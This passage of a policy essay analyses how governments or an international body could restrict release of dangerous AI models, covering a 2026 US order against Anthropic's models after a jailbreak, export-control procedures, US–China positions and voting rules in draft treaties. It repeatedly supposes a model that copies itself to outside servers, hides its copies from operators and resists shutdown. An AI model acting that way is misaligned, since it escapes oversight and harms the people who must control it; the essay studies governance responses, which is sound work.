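Export controls depend on who receives something, so Lutnick barred foreigners from the models and left Americans free to use them. An American criminal could have exploited the same jailbreak, while researchers in allied countries lost access. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted by The Straits Times, called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research. Some of those employees might have helped repair the flaw.

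A restriction aimed at the ability might have required Anthropic to block all requests for vulnerability research until testers had examined the jailbreak, while lawyers and novelists kept using Fable 5. That might have taken longer to arrange than switching everything off, but Anthropic already had filters for such requests and could have tightened them while it worked on a precise fix.

Export controls would be even less suited to the example of the self-copying model. The US government could send a letter on day 1, but the developer could still release the model to Americans on day 21, and a copy running on a server in Ohio might be as dangerous as one in Singapore.

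### What Amazon's warning shows about capture

Amazon had invested in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, but also sold its own AI models. That gave it reasons to protect Anthropic and some reason to want it restrained, so its financial interests alone do not explain its warning.

The case shows that a large company could reach senior officials quickly and that its evidence could lead to a restriction within days. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, but officials themselves gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. A firm could try the same method with an exaggerated report to hurt a competitor.

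It does not show that Amazon did this. The available accounts describe Amazon raising concerns, not asking for a worldwide ban. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak was real before blocking it, and Amazon later helped review the evidence. Outside researchers are often the first to find a flaw in a model, so a trigger holder that refused tips from companies would miss real dangers.

It is unclear how thoroughly the government checked Amazon's report. The entertainment site We Got This Covered, summarising Politico's account, wrote that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. This is weak, second-hand evidence, and "verified" could mean anything from reading the report to repeating the test. Officials relied on their own experts if the agency repeated the test and compared the result with other models, but mostly on Amazon if it only read the report.

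There is also suspicion about the government's motives. Earlier in the year, it had placed Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities.

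OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, which suggests that officials did not simply single out Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but objected to "the government picking the customers". The comparison is not conclusive, because OpenAI agreed to a request while Anthropic received an order. If officials had published a capability threshold and applied it to both companies, their motives would have mattered less.

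### A slower procedure with an expiry date

US export law already has a more open way to control new items. The regulations list controlled items by code, and the 0Y521 series is a holding category for items that do not yet have a permanent place on the list. Mayer Brown suggests the government could use it for AI models once officials identify which technical features concern them.

The Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an item. They must conclude that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control. The control lasts one year. The Commerce Department can extend it up to twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed an equivalent control to the relevant group of exporting countries. After that, a senior official must find that keeping the control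 serves national security or foreign policy.

| | Letter to Anthropic | 0Y521 category |
|---|---|---|
| Departments that must agree | Commerce | Commerce, Defense and State |
| Who must comply | One company | Every exporter of the described item |
| Publication | Leaked after four days | Required from the start |
| Duration | Until Commerce withdraws it | One year, with extensions |
| Link to an international rule | None | Needed for the first two extensions |

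In January 2020, the government used the category for software that trained neural networks to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite and aerial images. The department described the software by its features, including an interface for marking examples and a method for correcting differences in scale and colour. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The control took effect on the day of publication, and the public could comment afterwards.

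That description was narrow enough for a company to tell whether its product was covered. A similar description of an AI ability would apply equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors. But officials would need time to agree on a test, and they might define the ability too narrowly, as happened with the Novichok list.

The expiry date is less strict than it looks. The department extended the 2020 control in January 2021 and again in January 2022 because the exporting countries had not agreed on a common one. For a treaty, the useful part of this procedure would be the requirement to propose a common rule before extending a national one. The first period would last weeks instead of a year, because a year is a long time for software.

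The two methods could also work in sequence. A letter could stop a release on the first day and expire after 30 days unless the three departments had published a general control by then. After the Nvidia letter, the bureau took 42 days to issue a general rule. That wait was fairly short but longer than 30 days, and the bureau had probably begun drafting before it wrote to the company.

### Why allies adopted parallel controls

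The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is the main group of countries that coordinate export controls on military goods and civilian technology with military uses. It has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. The members agree on lists of items to control, and each applies the lists through its own laws. Every member must agree to a change, and the members normally adopt changes once a year, in December.

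Even agreed changes can take years to implement. In December 2013 the members decided to control tools used with "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defences. When the United States published a draft rule in 2015, security researchers complained that it would also restrict the ordinary work of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. The members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the US rule took effect only in March 2022. The Fable 5 dispute centred on the same difficulty, because a request that helps a defender find a flaw can also help an attacker.

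Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement much harder. Western governments accused Russia of blocking new entries, and several of them stopped waiting for consensus. Spain adopted its own controls on quantum computers and other advanced technology in 2023. France, Britain and Canada followed with similar lists in 2024. The United States published its own list that September and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls.

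This waiver gave allies a reason to copy the list, since their companies could then trade more easily with American ones. In November 2025, about two and a half years after the Spanish decision, the European Union put many of the same items on its common list. Controls that began in a few countries now bind all 27 member states, and no single government outside the group could stop this.

The United States also acted first on chip-making equipment, restricting sales to China in October 2022 without waiting for its allies. Chinese chipmakers could still buy important machines from Japan and the Netherlands. Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch controls took effect after 329 days. The United States had put considerable pressure on both governments, so their decisions to follow were not purely voluntary.

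### A common rule or a substitute for one

These cases suggest that one state's controls can become a common rule among its allies if it publishes a technical description they can put into their own laws and they have a reason to follow, such as a shared adversary or easier trade. Even then, the process took most of a year for chip equipment and longer for quantum computers. If a provisional restriction on an AI capability depended on other countries copying it, their developers could release similar models in the meantime.

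The June order gave other governments almost nothing to copy, because it named two products but no capability, and Lutnick gave no reasons they could assess. It also treated allies as potential adversaries. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the government had shown it would "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use", as quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A government worried about losing access may invest in domestic models, or in models with published weights that Washington cannot withdraw. Either would make later restrictions harder to enforce.

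In the short term, the US government made private arrangements with individual companies instead of setting a rule. Anthropic promised to cooperate on future releases, and OpenAI told officials which partners would receive GPT-5.6. Both companies described these as steps towards a regular process, and Anthropic hoped its work with the government might eventually help with global coordination. But other governments had no part in either arrangement, even though their citizens had lost access to the models.

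Parallel controls among allies would also leave out China, the country many of the controls are meant to restrain. The Commerce Department can order an American company to stop serving foreigners, but it cannot stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model in Shanghai. China could also respond with its own export controls. Each country would then keep its models from the other's users while its companies kept developing and using the same abilities at home.

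A treaty could make a national order more likely to lead to a common one. It could require any party that restricts a model because of a new ability to notify the others within a day and describe the ability in terms they can test. The others could then decide whether to adopt the same restriction while the first order was still in force. A state could provide this description without revealing its intelligence sources, which Britain largely kept secret after the 2018 Salisbury poisoning.

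## Would the United States and China accept a trigger they do not control?

The US government could enforce its June order itself, but an international trigger holder would depend on national governments to enforce its restrictions. Biometric Update points out that most developers of frontier AI are in the United States or China. If those two governments ignored a restriction, it would take effect mainly in countries whose companies had no comparable model.

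Both countries have given outsiders some power over them. Any other party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection in the United States or China, and a majority on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can oblige both to control a drug. But neither country has yet lost a technology it considers vital as a result.

### What Washington has refused

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, he criticised WHO's handling of COVID-19, the political influence of its member states and the size of American contributions.

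On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, his government also rejected the amended International Health Regulations, which it believed would otherwise bind the country even after it left the World Health Organization. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. objected that the amendments threatened America's sovereign right to make its own health policy. Since the government rejected rules about an international official's non-binding advice, it would probably also reject binding orders from such an official.

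The administration has taken a similar line on AI. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it supported cooperation among like-minded countries but complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

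The June order shows that his administration will restrict a model when it holds the power itself. It has been less willing to bind itself or its companies to a general rule. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to stop a release.

American policy could change before negotiators finished a treaty. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 voted, 34 could block it, so even a president who wanted an outside trigger might not be able to join one.

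### What Beijing has proposed

China's government speaks more favorably of international rules than the United States does, but it has not offered to put its companies under foreign control. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. It also asked states to respect one another's sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI.

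In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it mainly as a way to share technology and skills, especially with developing countries. In an action plan published at the same time, the government called for risk testing, shared information about threats and joint work on emergency responses. Neither proposal would give an international body the power to stop a company's model.

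Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That aim would clearly cover the self-copying model, because the model hides its copies from the people who run the servers. But the two countries could agree on the aim without settling who may act on it.

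China could also demand looser chip controls in return for accepting a trigger. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Washington would find it hard to loosen these controls because, according to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

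### The bilateral dialogue

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first AI dialogue in September 2026. The governments set the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported that Bessent said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

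The United States and China have not agreed on what to call the technology. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but went on using "artificial intelligence". This difference is small, but a trigger would require the two countries to agree on much harder definitions, such as what counts as a model copying itself.

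It is also unclear from public statements who will staff the incident channel or what must happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American developer reported the self-copying model on day 1, Washington could warn Beijing that afternoon, and the release could still go ahead on day 21.

Washington might withhold the warning, because a warning about a new ability would show a rival that the ability is within reach. A useful warning might also contain clues about how to build it. After the September summit, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both governments would have less reason to withhold warnings once an incident was public or had crossed their borders.

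The November understanding that humans must take part in military decisions is also not firmly documented. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks mentioned it, so it rests on Bessent's description. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that in its written summary.

### A call to convene states

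Twenty-two leaders asked for a stronger international body in September 2026, but their proposal also stops short of a trigger. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the appeal at the United Nations. The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three parts:

1. Companies should adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
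2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The appeal therefore launched without any of the four countries named in the section on voting rules as possible members of a developer camp. More than 30 leaders had signed by the end of October.

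Such an institution could call states to a meeting but could not restrict a model. In the self-copying example, a scientific panel might report on day 2 that the model had crossed a threshold, and governments might meet on day 5. That is much better than waiting seven months. But if the developer's government said at the meeting that it would allow the release, the other governments could only object.

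Convening would still help, because a government would have to defend its choice to countries that might suffer from it, and other governments could prepare their own restrictions while 16 days remained. These benefits depend on the thresholds being defined beforehand, and Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the leaders did not define them. Without a definition, the developer's government could argue that no threshold had been crossed and that no meeting was due.

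Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). The agency has its own inspectors and a Board that can find a state in breach, so the comparison suggests a stronger body than the text he signed does. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards and also cited the agency as a model for verification. According to Biometric Update, it remains open whether a body under such a convention could enforce its decisions or would leave enforcement to governments. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December.

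### Three designs from AI companies

About a month after the June order, the heads of the leading American AI companies broadly agreed that the federal government should regulate them, but disagreed about who should hold the authority. An article in TechCentral compares their proposals.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and most of its board members would be independent experts. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

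In that second stage, experts would judge the model, but their verdict would have force only because American law barred models that failed from the US market. The rule would apply to Chinese models offered in the United States, but it would not stop a Chinese company from releasing a model elsewhere. Hassabis did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, had meanwhile published the weights of its latest model. Its founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes people safer than technological barriers do.

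Dario Amodei of Anthropic would give the authority to a new federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models. An agency bound by statute would be more predictable than a letter from the Commerce Secretary, but one government would still make the decision. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June, ruled out a comparable regulator, saying "there will not be an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

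Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum led by the United States. Of the three designs, this one gives other governments the clearest role, but a forum can only convene its members unless they agree to give it more power. China is unlikely to join a body led by its main rival, just as the United States is unlikely to hand authority to an organisation based in Shanghai.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, doubts that voluntary schemes work. He points out that international bodies on banking and money laundering succeeded because countries or firms that ignored their standards faced penalties. A standards body would also leave the US government's export-control powers in place, so Washington could still bypass the agreed tests, as it did in June. The designs would make restrictions on American companies more orderly, but they do not solve the problem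 of getting Washington and Beijing to accept the same arrangement.

### Who bears the cost of the first restriction

A simple example shows why a government might refuse a restriction that would benefit both countries. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each have a model with the same dangerous ability. Restricting either model would spare each country 3 units of harm, but the company's own country would lose 4 units of benefit.

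| | China restricts its model | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| US restricts its model | US +2, China +2 | US −1, China +3 |
| US does not | US +3, China −1 | 0 for both |

Each country does better by not restricting its own model, whatever the other does, yet both would gain if both restricted their models. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An outside trigger could help by imposing both restrictions on the same day, provided each government could check that the other was complying.

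But a new ability usually appears in one company first. If only the American company has it, a restriction leaves the United States 1 unit worse off and China 3 units better off. Trump said in September that the United States led China by at least a year. If he is right, a 30-day order would normally expire about 11 months before a Chinese company had anything to restrict, so nearly every order would leave the United States worse off.

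A treaty could spread this burden by applying the restriction to every company that develops the ability. A Chinese company would then face the same 30-day wait when it caught up, unless testers had already shown that the ability was safe. The US government would still have to trust that the rule would be enforced a year later. If China took the lead, as Trump fears, the two governments' interests in such a rule would be reversed.

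### Four concessions and what they cost

A veto would be the easiest concession to explain, since both countries already have one in the UN Security Council. But it would let each country protect its own companies, which a trigger is supposed to prevent.

The earlier error-cost model gives a rough idea of how much benefit would be lost if the two countries vetoed restrictions or stayed out of the treaty. A group of parties that acts on day 6 has a net benefit of 0.78 per report when avoidable harm is 20 units. If nine in ten reports concern American or Chinese models, and the home governments veto half of the restrictions on them, the benefit falls to 0.43. If the two countries stayed out, it would be about 0.08.

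By that measure, a treaty with a veto is much better than one without the United States and China. But the comparison overstates the benefit, because a government that lets a restriction through might well have imposed it anyway. A veto also allows one government to stop the others from acting together. Making vetoes public would discourage careless ones. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto in the Security Council, and an AI treaty could require the vetoing government to publish its reasons within a day.

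An opt-out does less harm to the other members, because a country that uses it exempts only itself. The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whale hunting, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, but its treaty lets any member opt out of a decision by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing waters.

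A single opt-out may be enough to defeat the purpose of an AI restriction, whereas a whaling ban can protect many whales even if one country ignores it. If the country that opts out is home to the only company with the self-copying model, the remaining members can restrict only imports. Their restriction could still matter if it closed large markets to the model, as the Japanese case suggests.

Governments can also create an opt-out in their own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its main articles, but the American law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If an AI treaty offered no opt-out, governments might therefore create an informal one, with no deadline and no duty to give reasons.

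Both governments would have to concede less if the treaty limited the trigger to signs that people are losing control of a model, such as the model copying itself to outside servers or resisting shutdown. This is close to what Xi and the Trump administration say they want. In 2024, prominent Western and Chinese researchers went further and called for a ban on autonomous replication, according to Transformer. Supporters of the ban included Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

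Both governments would probably insist on excluding military systems, and perhaps their intelligence agencies' cyber tools. A developer could then escape a restriction by handing its model to a defence ministry. A narrow list of grounds for restriction would also miss unforeseen abilities. The treaty could let the parties add grounds later, but each addition would reopen the argument about sovereignty.

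Non-binding alarms leave both governments free to do nothing. They can still be useful, because other countries learn which model to examine and the developer's government finds it harder to claim ignorance. Yet the American rejection of the health amendments shows that a government may refuse even advice from an institution it distrusts.

A formally binding order may also have little more force in American courts than an alarm. In 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington considered limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed on. It held that decisions the parties made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. Unless Congress passed a law to implement the trigger holder's orders, a developer could probably ignore them without breaking American law.

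A narrow scope with an opt-out looks more useful than a veto, because willing governments can act while the unwilling one explains its refusal. But in the most dangerous case, where the developer's home country refuses, the others could only apply whatever pressure they had.

### Restricting access to other countries' markets

Countries without leading AI companies can apply some of that pressure through their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU's members and others admit AI products only from companies that meet common safety rules, including testing before release and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal, which also includes shared testing facilities and a joint system for reporting incidents. They want the countries to agree on a plan before an AI summit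 in Geneva in June 2027.

This approach puts pressure on the company directly, so it does not need the consent of the company's home government. Suppose a company expects to earn a quarter of a new model's revenue in the coalition's markets. Delaying the model everywhere for 30 days would cost it 30 days of revenue. Exclusion from the coalition's markets alone would cost as much after 120 days, so the threat of a longer exclusion should persuade a company that cares mainly about money. If those markets provided only a tenth of the revenue, the coalition would need to threaten an exclusion of more than 300 days.

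The condition would have to cover the company's conduct everywhere, because an escaped copy could reach any country. But a demand that an American company delay a release in America is much more provocative than a rule about what it may sell in Europe. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

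Many of these countries also depend on the United States for AI. On 15 November 2026, nine partners joined the United States in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Three of them, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the September appeal for control of frontier AI. If they closed their markets to an American model, Washington could respond by withholding other models, as it showed in June it could do.

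Restricting market access would have no effect on a company that keeps a model for its own use, little effect on one that publishes the weights for anyone to download, and less effect on a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home. Its great advantage is that some governments could start now. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, told the news agency AWP that a global agreement would take years, but that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing law, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants prison for company heads or fines in the billions for their firms.

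In the longer term, these countries could build advanced models of their own. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that they could do so within a few years by pooling their computing power, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. Success would give the coalition an alternative if the United States cut off access, and a place in any developer camp that had to approve a restriction. It would also add another developer to the race, and the governments backing it would have their own reasons to protect it.

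## Can the power be divided among several holders?

A treaty could make the power to trigger restrictions easier to accept by dividing it, so that whoever starts a restriction cannot decide alone how long it lasts. Domestic law already spreads the power to stop an AI system fairly widely. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists the provisions for halting AI systems in forty legal and policy instruments. Under the EU's AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it, and the organisation using it must suspend its use if there are signs of a risk. The provider may have to disable, withdraw or recall the system, and national authorities and the European Commission have their own powers.

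These holders can mostly act without waiting for one another. A treaty would more likely let one holder start a restriction and another decide whether it continues. The default rule for what happens if the second holder makes no decision then matters as much as the choice of holders.

### The thirty-day power in two draft treaties

The most detailed proposals of this kind come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* in September 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a revised version two months later.

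Both drafts ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Both drafts also restrict research that would make AI more capable in general.

A director-general can immediately change the computation limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it.

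An emergency power might be necessary to lower the computation limits quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it falls about 9 per cent in thirty days, which a council could handle at its ordinary meetings. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After another discovery of that size, a training run of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP could produce a model that had previously needed 10^24. The director-general could lower the limit to match on the same day.

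A thirty-day emergency change is less suitable for lowering the limit on cluster size. Scher and colleagues think the limit might have to fall from 16 processors to eight, but their draft initially gives states 120 days to find the larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. If owners of smaller clusters also had 120 days to comply, the emergency change would lapse before most of them had moved anything.

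The emergency power would not stop the release of the self-copying model on day 21, because that model has already finished training.

Both drafts contain a separate power to pause a training run, or a class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the agency considers it safe to continue. Unlike an emergency change, it has no expiry date and needs no confirmation. That is reasonable for a single run, because the pause burdens only one developer. But a pause on a "class of training runs" could stop much of an industry, and it is hard to see why it should have weaker limits than a change to a threshold.

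### Two very different councils

The drafts give the director-general almost the same emergency power, but they put very different councils in charge of confirming its use.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Votes needed to confirm | Consensus, or a majority of those voting after 24 hours | Both members |
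| Appointing the director-general | Two-thirds majority | Both members |
| Amending the treaty | All parties, with a 90-day no-objection route | Council members only |
| Paying the regular budget | All parties | Council members |

The September council needs ten members for a quorum. If only ten attend and all of them vote, six can confirm a restriction, even if both the United States and China object. In the November draft, only the United States and China have votes, and neither can be outvoted. Its council can invite other states to join its discussions and can admit new members, but until it admits some, the two governments can amend a treaty that also binds the other parties.

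Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that it reflects where power lies and can change the rules faster. It would be faster only if the two governments agreed. The arrangement also exposes the director-general to pressure over reappointment. Both drafts allow a second four-year term, but under the November draft either government could block it.

### Could a veto end a restriction before day thirty?

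The November draft is unclear about whether one government could cancel an emergency change during its first thirty days. One clause lets each council member veto the decisions of the technical body, which the director-general heads, with no waiting period. Another provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only in connection with approval after that.

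A lawyer for the director-general would argue that the specific clause overrides the general one, since an emergency power is of little use if an objector can cancel it at once. A lawyer for the objecting government could cite the commentary by Scher and colleagues, who write that the technical body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". The commentary makes it more likely that an early veto is allowed. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which fits either reading.

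If an early veto is possible, the director-general's power over American and Chinese companies is little stronger than a recommendation to their governments. If a change affected an American developer, Washington could cancel it the day it took effect. Negotiators could prevent this by adding one sentence that bars a veto during the first thirty days, though the two governments might then refuse to sign.

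### The arithmetic of confirmation

A simple calculation shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose every council member votes, supports a restriction with probability 0.7 independently of the others, and never changes their mind. Suppose also that the September council cannot cancel a restriction early, since its draft does not explicitly allow this.

| Rule | Chance of lasting 30 days | Chance of continuing after that |
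|---|---|---|
| Majority of 15 must confirm | 100% | 95% |
| Two members must both confirm, no early veto | 100% | 49% |
| Two members must both confirm, early veto | 49% | 49% |
| Two members must both agree to end it | 91% | 91% |

The 95 per cent is the chance that at least eight of 15 members vote yes. If only ten attend, six votes are enough and the chance falls to 85 per cent. With two veto-holders, the chance that both approve is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. The last row reverses the default rule, so that the restriction continues unless both members vote to end it. Each votes to end it with probability 0.3, so the chance that both do is 9 per cent.

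Reversing the default makes no difference to the 15-member council. A restriction survives 95 per cent of the time whether it takes eight votes to confirm it or eight votes to end it, because at least eight members usually support it. The default rule matters most when a few members can block a decision.

A high survival rate is desirable only for justified restrictions. Suppose instead that each member supports a justified restriction with probability 0.9 and a mistaken one with probability 0.2.

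| Rule | Justified restrictions that continue | Mistaken restrictions that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 15 must confirm | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Two members must both confirm | 81% | 4% |
| Two members must both agree to end it | 99% | 36% |

For a two-member body, negotiators have to choose which error to accept. Requiring confirmation loses about a fifth of the justified restrictions, while requiring agreement to end restrictions leaves more than a third of the mistaken ones in place. The larger council avoids both errors in the calculation only because its 15 members are assumed to judge independently.

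### What bloc voting does to the numbers

Real council members have allies, trade with one another and often rely on the same intelligence. Suppose five of the 15 always vote together, with a 0.7 probability of supporting a restriction, while the other ten still decide independently. The chance of confirmation falls from 95 to 81 per cent. With a bloc of seven, it is 72 per cent. A bloc of eight decides every vote, so the chance is 70 per cent, the same as for a council with one member.

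With two members, a correlation between their votes can raise or lower the share of restrictions they confirm. If the United States and China always voted alike, they would confirm 70 per cent of restrictions instead of 49 per cent. If each tended to oppose what the other supported, the figure could fall as low as 40 per cent.

Opposition is more likely when a restriction affects only one country's company. Suppose the home state supports such a restriction with probability 0.4 and its rival with probability 0.95. If both had to confirm the restriction, it would survive only 38 per cent of the time. If both had to agree to end it, it would survive 97 per cent of the time, mainly because the rival would rarely vote to end it. China and the United States could each keep the other's models off the market indefinitely by withholding their votes. Neither government would accept such a rule without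 a firm time limit.

### When emergency powers last

The UN Security Council has run a system with the same default. From 1999 it ordered states to freeze the assets of people and groups linked to the Taliban and later al-Qaeda. Removing a name from the sanctions list required consensus in a committee of all 15 Council members, so a single government could keep someone on it. People on the list had no hearing and often did not know the evidence against them.

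In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, largely because he had been unable to answer the case against him. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 and reversed the default two years later, so that a name the ombudsperson recommends removing now comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the full Council.

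The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen calls this a "rollback effect" in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations). He contrasts it with a "ratchet effect", in which an exceptional power becomes normal. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to make supporting terrorism a crime. Vabulas's (2020) review, *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, describes this as ruling by decree instead of relying on states' consent. Some governments resisted at first, but the Council went on to legislate for all states in other fields.

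Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, finds that the WHO and the EU have also stretched their authority during crises. Under the pre-2005 health rules, the WHO could do little more than collect and share information, according to Völkerrechtsblog. It nevertheless advised travellers to avoid Toronto and other places during the 2003 SARS outbreak, and governments then gave it the power to issue such advice in the 2005 Regulations. The WHO adopted better standards of transparency, participation and review only after its later decisions were criticised. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, warn that emergency powers make it easier to treat further problems as emergencies, and look for institutional limits to contain this.

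In his book, Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the different outcomes largely to arguments about proportionality. Emergency powers tend to last when their defenders can present them as proportionate, and to shrink when opponents can show that they are excessive. Opponents of the terrorism lists could point to identifiable victims, and courts were willing to hear those victims' cases. The duty to pass new criminal laws fell on every state, so it did not single out any individual as the lists had singled out Kadi.

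An AI developer whose model was restricted would be in a much stronger position than Kadi to fight the order, because it would have more money and a government might take its side. Orders against named models would therefore face constant pressure to be reversed. A lower computation limit would also burden companies that do not yet exist, and these cannot complain or sue. The general rules that MIRI's director-general could change are therefore more likely than orders against named models to produce a ratchet.

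An expiry date on each order does not stop the director-general from gradually using the power for less serious dangers. Both drafts provide for a review conference every three years, and a treaty could make the trigger power lapse unless that conference renewed it. But then a government that wanted to abolish the power would only have to obstruct the conference.

Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, argues that expert organisations managing a crisis have to make political choices, and that their decisions often appear unjustifiable both scientifically and politically. Ordinary deliberation could help connect the evidence to the choice, but disasters often leave no time for it. Dividing the power to trigger restrictions would let governments deliberate after a restriction had begun. This would not help if the first decision caused irreversible losses, such as the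 failure of a small company with one product.

### Which safeguards would work?

A thirty-day limit achieves little if the director-general can issue the same order again on day 31, which neither draft forbids. A ban on reissuing orders should cover any new order based on the same evidence about the same model, however it is worded. New evidence, such as a second escape, should still allow a new restriction. Otherwise developers could treat the first order's expiry as permanent clearance.

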